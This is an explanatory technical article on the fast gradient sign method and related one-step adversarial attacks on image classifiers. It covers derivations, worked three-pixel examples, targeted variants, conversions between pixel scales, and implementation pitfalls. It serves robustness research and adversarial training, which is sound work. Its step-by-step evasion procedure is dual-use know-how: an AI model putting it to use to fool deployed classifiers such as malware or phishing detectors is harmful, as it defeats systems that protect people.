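# Gradient-sign attacks on image classifiers and how to check them

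## Adversarial images and the setting of the attack

A gradient-sign attack alters a digital image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, is likely to put it in the wrong category. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error measure. The altered image often looks unchanged to a person. The best-known version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers use gradient-sign attacks to measure how easily small changes mislead a classifier, and to make training images for classifiers meant to withstand such changes.

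### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values; a colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most machine-learning software divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

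pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the classifier predicts the first class.

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many labelled images. The probabilities are only the model's estimates, and a network can assign a very high probability to a wrong class.

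As long as the loss on an image stays below log 2, about 0.69, the classifier gives the true class more than half the probability and so still predicts it. An attack may therefore raise the loss on every image yet leave many predictions unchanged.

### The input gradient

Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to lower the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. An attacker uses the same method to compute the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes, with the weights held fixed.

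The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ. Let tₖ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The derivative of the loss L with respect to logit k is pₖ − tₖ, and both gradients follow from it:

- for a weight, ∂L/∂wₖᵢ = (pₖ − tₖ) xᵢ
- for a pixel, ∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) wₖᵢ

With ten classes and 784 pixels, each of the two gradients takes 7,840 multiplications. In the example with three logits, suppose the first class is the true one and one pixel has weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 towards the logits. The pixel's entry in the input gradient is then about −0.21, so brightening it would lower the loss. An attacker therefore darkens the pixel, and darkening it by 0.1 adds roughly 0.02 to the loss.

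The input gradient also takes little computation in deeper networks. At each layer, the backward pass computes one product for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer below. Training doesn't need the derivative with respect to the first layer's inputs, so software usually skips it. An attacker needs that derivative but can skip the weight products, so the input gradient takes about as much computation as the gradient in an ordinary training step, or less. Estimating it by changing one pixel at a time would take 784 extra runs of the network for a small grey image and about 150,000 for a typical photograph.

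Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 paper that they reposted in 2017, wrote out the chain rule for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output and wₖ is the weight from that unit to the final output. The factor g(1 − g) is at most 0.25 and drops to about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. A very confident network can therefore have a tiny gradient whose signs are still correct, unless the computer has rounded it to zero.

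### Adversarial images and the budget ε

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), where it meant images with imperceptibly small changes that a network no longer classifies correctly. In practice, the term now also includes altered images that fail to fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of their adversarial examples that a network misclassifies, which would always be 100% if the term covered only successful attacks. A workable definition is therefore an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier is likely to get it wrong.

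"Slightly" needs a measure. Gradient-sign attacks use the max norm, also written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, and all the values may change by that much at once. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values. The altered values must also stay within the valid pixel range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to clip any value outside the range to the nearest end of it.

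Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier's answer should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument supports only very small budgets. The choice of budget is a convention that depends on the kind of image. For handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, about sixty times 1/255, on the grounds that each pixel in those images amounts to ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits.

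The budget is also meaningless without its pixel scale. A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale. Many programs then subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. If that deviation is 0.25, a budget of 0.031 becomes about 0.125 in the network's units. Applying either value at the wrong stage makes the attack four times too weak or too strong.

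Other measures of size are also used. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives attacks for the max norm, the Euclidean distance ℓ2, and ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels. A change's size in one measure does not by itself determine its size in another. If all n values in an image change by exactly ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√n, so a uniform change of 0.1 has an ℓ2 size of 2.8 on a 784-pixel image and about 39 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

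Three collections of labelled images supply most of the published figures:

- MNIST consists of grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes, with 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour images of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, also with 10,000 test images.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, consists of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers commonly crop to 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels; they test on its 50,000 validation images, because the organisers withheld the labels of the official test set.

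### What the attacker knows and wants

The measured success of an attack depends on what the experimenters allowed the attacker to know and do. Biggio and colleagues described an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change the data, and later work has largely used the same scheme.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. The main case is the white-box attack, which uses the model's own weights and gradients, as basic FGSM does. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the answers. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who lacks the model but can collect similar data, train a substitute and attack that, hoping the result also works on the real target.

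An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls these goals "error-generic" and "error-specific". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the untargeted attack as a step that raises the loss on the true label, and the targeted attack as a step that lowers the loss on the label the attacker wants. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts as success. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, many of them similar to the true one, such as another breed of dog.

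The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for adversarial machine learning. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft revision, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), for comment until 18 December. The draft builds on earlier editions and lists "evasion" among its keywords, but image classifiers are no longer central. NIST's announcement (2026) describes the focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. The classification below comes from the latest final edition, published under the same title in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

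Vassilev and colleagues place these attacks under "Evasion" (identifier NISTAML.022), one of the "Integrity Violations" against predictive AI. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives". Evasion takes place at deployment, and the attacker changes the input images but not the training data or the weights. The taxonomy lists FGSM among the "Optimization-based methods" for white-box evasion, as a single iteration of gradient descent. Black-box evasion has its own identifier, NISTAML.025.

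Their definition of white-box access covers full knowledge of the system, including its training data, whereas FGSM needs only the network, its weights and a label for each image. They say the purpose of studying such a well-informed attacker is to test systems against the worst case. Real attackers may use much cruder methods. They describe a case in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. White-box figures are therefore best read as measurements of a classifier, and are only a rough guide to how criminals will attack it.

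### The first attacks and their cost

Deliberate evasion of classifiers predates deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to theoretical work of 1988 and to papers of 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues added a gradient method for nonlinear classifiers, including support vector machines and small neural networks. Their attack starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly steps down the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score. Whenever a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, the method projects the sample back to that limit, and it stops when further steps bring no real gain. They aimed for a sample that the classifier accepts with high confidence, because a small shift in the threshold would let a defender catch one that barely passes. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and then on detectors of malware in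 PDF files, which they found easy to evade.

In the same year, and independently, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for image recognition had the same weakness at distortions a person can hardly see. They posed the attack as a search for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 size, that makes the network give a chosen wrong label l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a substitute:

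c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises the size of the change, the second rewards progress towards the wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. An outer search varied c, and for each value they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and here keeps pixels within their limits. The paper describes the outer search as finding the smallest c that succeeds, which is puzzling because a smaller c penalises large changes less. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* restates the aim as finding the c that gives an adversarial image at minimum distance, which is the better version to follow when reimplementing the attack. That paper also writes the first term as a squared distance.

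The attack succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. For one small MNIST network with two hidden layers, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to bring accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors at all in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. (These distortions are root-mean-square averages over the pixels. They equal ε only when every pixel moves by the same amount, as it does in FGSM before clipping; an L-BFGS perturbation is uneven, and its largest single change exceeds its average.)

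Szegedy and colleagues saw that such images might be useful in training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% when they used only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the input images.

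Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that training on adversarial examples had not been practical because L-BFGS required so much computation, and that this was part of the reason nobody had shown such training to beat the best existing methods. L-BFGS needs a new gradient at every iteration, and the outer search repeats the whole run for each value of c. If the search tries ten values of c with twenty gradients each, one image takes 200 backward passes, and one round through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes twelve million. The network's weights also change during training, so examples made early become outdated. FGSM needs one backward pass per image, so the same round takes 60,000.

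## Computing a one-step adversarial image

FGSM replaces the L-BFGS search with a single formula. For an image x with true label y, the adversarial image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so the size of an entry has no effect on how far its pixel moves.

### Where the formula comes from

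Write g for the input gradient at x, and η for the change x′ − x. The attacker's problem is to make J(x + η) as large as possible while every entry of η stays between −ε and ε. For a deep network, an exact solution is usually out of reach. FGSM solves an easier problem, in which a linear approximation around x stands in for the loss:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

The term J(x) does not depend on η, so only the dot product Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ matters. Each pixel value contributes one term to it and has its own limit, and moving one pixel does not use up any of another pixel's allowance. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. The product gᵢηᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which is the FGSM step. Adding up the terms gives the gain:

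J(x′) − J(x) ≈ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of the gradient's absolute entries, ‖g‖₁, is its ℓ1 norm. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports that in an undefended 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, the largest ℓ1 norm on any test image was about 2,729, with pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. If the linear approximation held on that image, changing every pixel value by 1/255 would add about 10.7 to the loss. In a nine-layer network, the largest norm was about 490, which corresponds to an increase of 1.9.

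Finlay and colleagues also prove that the approximation error is of order ε², so halving a small ε cuts the error to about a quarter. Their proof uses a Taylor expansion and so assumes that the loss curves smoothly near the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the same leading term but guarantees only that the error shrinks faster than ε. This weaker result needs only a derivative at x, which suits networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the network's loss has kinks where units switch on or off.

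The same reasoning works for other measures of size. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) studies sign steps as a general way to minimise a function, and derives them by choosing the direction of fastest descent under a limit on the norm. An attacker moves in the opposite direction to raise the loss. The best achievable change equals the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest dot product the gradient can have with any vector of length 1. The dual of the max norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

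### An example with three pixels

A logistic regression model with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It computes a score s = w·x + b and assigns the label +1 the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so it predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. Take

w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6)

with true label +1 and a budget of ε = 0.15. The score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.599. For this label, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) and its gradient is −(1 − σ(s))w, or about −0.401 times the weights.

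| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Gradient entry | Change | New value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.803 | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.300 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | +0.401 | +0.15 | 0.55 | −0.150 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.201 | −0.15 | 0.45 | −0.075 |

The score falls by 0.525, from 0.4 to −0.125. The probability of the correct label drops to 0.469 and the prediction flips to −1. The fall equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.15 × 3.5, so the smallest ε that brings the score to zero is 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114.

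Of the eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.15, only the FGSM combination of signs flips the label. The next best combination lowers pixel 1 and raises pixels 2 and 3, leaving the score at 0.025.

The example can also be used to check the size of the error. The loss rises by 0.245, from 0.513 to 0.758, while the predicted increase, ε‖g‖₁, is 0.211. With half the budget, the loss rises by 0.114 and the predicted increase is 0.105. The gap shrinks from 0.034 to 0.008, to about a quarter of its size, as the ε² rule implies.

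### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for logistic regression, no other change within the budget raises the loss more than the FGSM step. The score is a linear function of the pixels, so the fall of 0.525 is exact. The loss rises whenever the score moves away from the true label, so the change that moves the score furthest away also raises the loss most.

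The step is exact in this sense even when the linear estimate of the loss is badly wrong. Suppose the model is very confident, with a score of 10, and the attack lowers the score to −1. The gradient at the starting point is tiny because 1 − σ(10) is about 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the increase in loss is only 0.0005, while the true increase is 1.31. This error doesn't affect the step, which depends only on the signs of the gradient.

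The equations in the original paper need some care in a reimplementation. Where Goodfellow and colleagues maximise a linear model's response, they print the change as sign(w) and leave out the factor ε. They also write that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w), which holds for the label +1 but not for −1, where it is +sign(w). The same slip affects their formula for the loss after the attack, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). For an image labelled −1, this formula gives a lower loss than the unaltered image has. The version that works for both labels is

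ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

In the three-pixel example, it gives ζ(0.525 − 0.4) = 0.758, which matches the direct calculation.

With more than two classes, the step can be inexact even for a single-layer model. The gradient entry for a pixel is Σₖ pₖwₖ minus the pixel's weight towards the true class, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k and wₖ is the pixel's weight towards that class. The entry therefore depends on the model's probabilities for all the classes. For example, if a pixel has no weight towards the true class, a weight of 1 towards one wrong class and a weight of −1 towards another, the sign of its entry depends on which wrong class has the higher probability. If changes to the other pixels reverse that order during the step, FGSM has moved this pixel the wrong way.

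A deep network adds another source of error. As the pixels change, some ReLU units switch on and others off, which changes the gradient, so the signs FGSM computes at x may be wrong at x′, or even halfway there. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) criticises FGSM because its fixed step of ε leaves much of the permitted region unexplored. The region is a box centred on x, and FGSM jumps to one corner. For a 28-by-28 grey image, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and the loss may be highest at a different corner or inside the box. The basic iterative method reduces this problem by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time, but it needs more backward passes.

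There is some evidence that networks are close enough to linear for one step to be useful. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the logit of the target class changed almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. The measurements used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a stronger, iterative attack had found the adversarial images. The result suggests that a straight path to a wrong answer often exists, but it doesn't establish that the gradient at x points along it.

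### The procedure

The following steps assume a trained network, pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget ε on the same scale.

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which disables random units during training, and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages.
2. Normalise the image as in training, run the network forward and record its prediction.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the true label, preferably from the logits, because a rounded probability can produce a gradient of zero.
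4. Run the backward pass as far as the input to obtain g, and leave the weights unchanged.
5. Replace each entry of g with its sign.
6. Add ε · sign(g) to the image on the 0-to-1 scale.
7. Clip every value to between 0 and 1.
8. Round to whole 8-bit values if the result has to be a real image file.
9. Normalise the new image, classify it and record whether the answer is wrong.

The current code in *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official PyTorch tutorial on FGSM, follows the same order for MNIST, without the rounding. It computes the gradient with respect to the normalised image, undoes the normalisation, adds the perturbation, clips and then normalises again. Mixing the normalised and unnormalised scales is harmless at step 5 because normalisation divides each pixel by a positive number, which rescales the gradient but doesn't change its signs.

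Inkawhich does not attack images that the network already gets wrong, and counts them as errors. Attacking them could distort the result, since a single step sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. The tutorial processes one image at a time, but a batch works equally well because, in evaluation mode, each image's loss depends only on its own pixels. Averaging the loss over the batch divides all the gradients by the same positive number, so their signs stay the same.

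The last step is one more forward pass to check whether the image is misclassified, because the formula does not guarantee that it will be (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, 2016).

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) avoids the backward pass. It runs the network forward, takes the activations r of one hidden layer, and estimates the gradient as Ar + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are the coefficients of a linear predictor. The rest of the attack is ordinary FGSM. Because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, errors in an entry's size do no harm as long as its sign is right.

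### Targeted attacks and attacks without the true label

To push an image towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and moves so as to reduce it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The targeted formula differs from the untargeted one in both the label and the sign in front of ε. Changing only one of them reverses the attack's effect. A minus sign with the true label makes the image easier to classify, raising the score from 0.4 to 0.925 in the three-pixel example. A plus sign with the target label moves the image away from the target. The attack's name doesn't always make clear which version a paper describes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, for example, gives only the targeted formula under the heading "Fast Gradient Sign".

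With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent, as *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) notes. With three classes, the steps can differ. Take the classifier from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a pixel with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3 for the three logits. If the first class is the true one, the pixel's entry in the untargeted gradient is 0.162 − 0.1 = 0.062, so FGSM brightens the pixel. For an attack that targets the third class, the entry is 0.162 + 0.3 = 0.462. The targeted attack subtracts the sign of the gradient, so it darkens the pixel.

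Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried two ways to choose the target class. One picks a class at random, and the other, which they call "step l.l.", picks the class with the lowest predicted probability. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one. In their paper on physical images, Kurakin and colleagues say this choice produces more interesting errors, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, than confusing two similar breeds.

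Their ImageNet figures for step l.l. also show that a single step can overshoot. With ε on the 0-to-255 scale, the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at ε = 4 and ε = 8, and 29.5% at ε = 16. A larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a perfect attack would never rise as ε increased.

An attacker may not have the true label. Kurakin and colleagues describe a version that uses the network's own prediction on the original image instead:

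x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, ŷ)), where ŷ is the predicted label

If the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted label ŷ equals the true label y, and the result is the same as ordinary FGSM. If the network gets the image wrong, the step moves away from the mistaken label and may correct the error. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label to evaluate defences, because a network trained on one-step adversarial images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation.

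Two further attacks need no label. "Fast entropy" steps in the direction that makes the predicted probabilities more even. The other attack maximises the cross-entropy between the full sets of predicted probabilities before and after the change. This cross-entropy is at its minimum when the two sets are equal, so its gradient at the original image is zero and a sign step from there leaves the image unchanged. An implementation therefore has to compute the gradient at a slightly shifted copy of the image.

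### Raw and ℓ2-normalised gradients

FGSM discards the relative sizes of the gradient entries. The simplest alternative keeps them:

x′ = x + c · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The drawback is that the size of the step now depends on the network's confidence. In the logistic model, the gradient is about 8,800 times smaller at a score of 10 than at a score of 0.4, so one value of c cannot suit both images. For this reason, published versions usually rescale the gradient to a fixed size. The ℓ2-normalised version is

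x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

Kurakin and colleagues use the name "fast grad. L₂" for the version that divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, and attribute it to Miyato and colleagues. Their "fast grad. L∞" divides by the gradient's largest absolute entry instead, so the most sensitive pixel moves by exactly ε and the others by less. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) uses the name "fast gradient method" for the version with an ℓ2 limit. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) groups all of these with FGSM as "one-step" or "one-shot" methods. Goodfellow and colleagues found that rotating the image by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial images.

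The three-pixel example shows how much the choice matters:

| Step | Changes to the three pixels | Largest change | ℓ2 size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step (FGSM), ε = 0.15 | −0.150, +0.150, −0.150 | 0.150 | 0.260 | −0.125 |
| Gradient scaled to a largest change of 0.15 | −0.150, +0.075, −0.038 | 0.150 | 0.172 | 0.006 |
| Gradient scaled to an ℓ2 size of 0.15 | −0.131, +0.065, −0.033 | 0.131 | 0.150 | 0.056 |
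| Gradient scaled to an ℓ2 size of 0.26 | −0.227, +0.113, −0.057 | 0.227 | 0.260 | −0.195 |

When the largest change is 0.15, the raw gradient step leaves the label unchanged because it uses only half of the allowed change on pixel 2 and a quarter on pixel 3. At an ℓ2 size of 0.26, the gradient step lowers the score further than FGSM does, but it moves pixel 1 by more than 0.15. Each step is the best one under its own measure, consistent with what Finlay and colleagues prove for both. Leplat and colleagues show that under an ℓ1 limit, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry. FGSM's changes add up to 0.45, and putting all of that on pixel 1 would lower the score to −0.5.

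On full-size photographs, the same ε produces changes of very different sizes under the two measures. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, FGSM changes an image by about 8,300 in ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2-normalised formula with the same ε changes it by only 16, a root-mean-square change of about 0.03 grey levels per value. Comparing the two attacks "at ε = 16" would therefore mostly measure this difference in size.

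### Converting ε between pixel scales

Only the width of the pixel scale affects ε, so the mean that normalisation subtracts plays no part in the conversion. Starting from an ε on the 0-to-1 scale, the conversions are:

- for pixels from 0 to 255, multiply by 255
- for pixels from −1 to 1, multiply by 2
- for normalised inputs, divide by the standard deviation used in the normalisation.

Inkawhich normalises MNIST with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, which gives these equivalents:

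| 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 | −1 to 1 | MNIST normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.013 |
| 0.031 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| 0.077 | 19.6 | 0.154 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

A budget of 0.25 in pixel units is 0.81 in normalised units. A program that adds 0.25 directly to the normalised image changes the pixels by only 0.077. On the tutorial's network, accuracy under attack is 96.1% at a true ε of 0.05, 87.4% at 0.1 and 27.2% at 0.25. The faulty program would therefore give an accuracy of roughly 90% and make the network look more robust than it is.

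Colour images often have a different standard deviation for each channel. The usual ImageNet values are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.137, 0.140 and 0.139 in normalised units. A single ε in those units would give the three colours slightly different pixel budgets. Unequal deviations also change the direction of raw-gradient and ℓ2-normalised steps, because they alter the proportions between the gradient's entries. For these steps, the attacker should compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

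Papers and software use different scales for ε. Kurakin and colleagues say they always state ε for pixels from 0 to 255, but for MNIST they give an ε of 0.3 and add that the data lie between 0 and 1. A tutorial from Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, sets the bounds of its FGSM attack at −1 and 1, so an ε of 0.1 there would equal 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Converting that ε to grey levels requires knowing exactly what the preprocessing did.

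In the field's best-known figure, Goodfellow and colleagues show a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = .007, the photograph looks the same, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Between the two photographs is the sign pattern alone, which looks like coloured noise and which the network labels "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

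The size of the change that an ε of .007 makes depends on the pixel scale. According to the caption, ε matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, which is a change of one grey level. One level is 0.0039 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the network's inputs probably had a range of about 2. On the 0-to-1 scale, .007 is 1.8 grey levels, so a reader who assumes that scale would make the perturbation nearly twice as large as the original. On the 0-to-255 scale, .007 is far too small for an image file to record. The picture is a single example, so its confidence figures don't show how often the attack works.

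### Clipping, rounding and zero gradients

Adding ε can push a pixel beyond white or below black. Kurakin and colleagues give a clipping rule that enforces both the pixel range and the budget, here for a single pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale:

Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

A single FGSM step never exceeds the budget, so only the limits of 0 and 255 have any effect. The limits of x ± ε matter when an attack takes several steps.

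Clipping reduces the gain, because a white pixel cannot get brighter. In the three-pixel example, a budget of 0.6 would take pixel 1 from 0.5 to −0.1. Clipping returns it to 0, and the final score is −1.5 instead of −1.7. For a linear model, the clipped step is still the best one, since each pixel has moved as far as it can in the right direction. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so many can move in only one direction. An experiment that omits clipping gives the network pixel values that no image could contain and is likely to exaggerate the attack's strength.

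The clipping limits must use the same scale as the image. After MNIST normalisation, black is −0.424 and white is 2.821. Clipping the normalised image to between 0 and 1 would turn black into dark grey and reduce white from 1 to 0.44 in pixel units. This change of 0.56 is more than twice even the large budget of 0.25.

Image files also require whole-number pixel values. If the original is an 8-bit image and ε is a whole number of grey levels, the FGSM image needs no rounding. But an ε of 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale is 1.785 levels, which rounds to 2 and exceeds the budget by 12%. An ε below half a level, about 0.002, rounds to zero, which restores the original image. To stay within the budget, an implementation should round ε down to a whole number of levels before adding the perturbation.

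*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that rounding rarely affects the success of FGSM at ε = 0.1 but matters for attacks that make much smaller changes. When rounding spoiled an adversarial image, the paper repaired it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which never failed for any of its attacks. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that some iterative attacks stop just beyond the boundary between two classes, so rounding can push the image back to the correct side. Rounding can also erase the ℓ2-normalised step, since a change of 0.03 grey levels disappears in an 8-bit file. Saving the image in a lossless format such as PNG avoids the further changes to pixel values that JPEG compression makes.

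The sign function needs a rule for a gradient entry of exactly zero. As Leplat and colleagues point out, every value between −1 and 1 is then equally good, because moving that pixel has no first-order effect on the function. Code normally uses sign(0) = 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged. This is harmless for a few pixels. But if rounding turns the entire gradient to zero, x′ is identical to the original image, yet the program still records a failed attack.

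## Why one small step can change the answer

FGSM changes no pixel value by more than ε, yet it often changes the classifier's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to linearity. A score that is a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels can change a lot when every pixel changes slightly in the right direction. Researchers had previously guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

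### How small changes add up

As in the three-pixel example, the sign step moves a linear score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n pixels, that is

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight. The largest pixel change is still ε, however many pixels there are. For an MNIST image with n = 784, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 9.8. In a two-class logistic model, a change of that size takes the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 0.5%.

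Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, and all the weights have the same size. The 784 pixels' contributions to the score then have random signs and mostly cancel. The change in the score averages zero, and half the time it is towards the correct class. Its standard deviation is εm√n = 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35, and the sign step moves the score √784 = 28 times as far.

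With unequal weights, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √n. For normally distributed weights, it is about 80% of √n, or 22 for MNIST. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √n is 388.

This cancellation also makes random noise a poor substitute for adversarial images in training. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise. A network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, and one trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%.

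### Tests on deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for one small step to change the answer. Designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Even when they use sigmoid units, which flatten out at extreme inputs, they tune the network so that the units stay mostly in their straighter middle range.

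The first test moved a single MNIST image of a 4 along its FGSM direction, over a wide range of positive and negative ε. The network used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. As ε varied, its ten logits changed in straight segments, and its wrong answers covered long, unbroken ranges. These long ranges count against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through image space, like the rational numbers among the reals, because such pockets should make wrong answers come and go along the line. However, this evidence comes from only one image. We learn little from the straight segments, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction.

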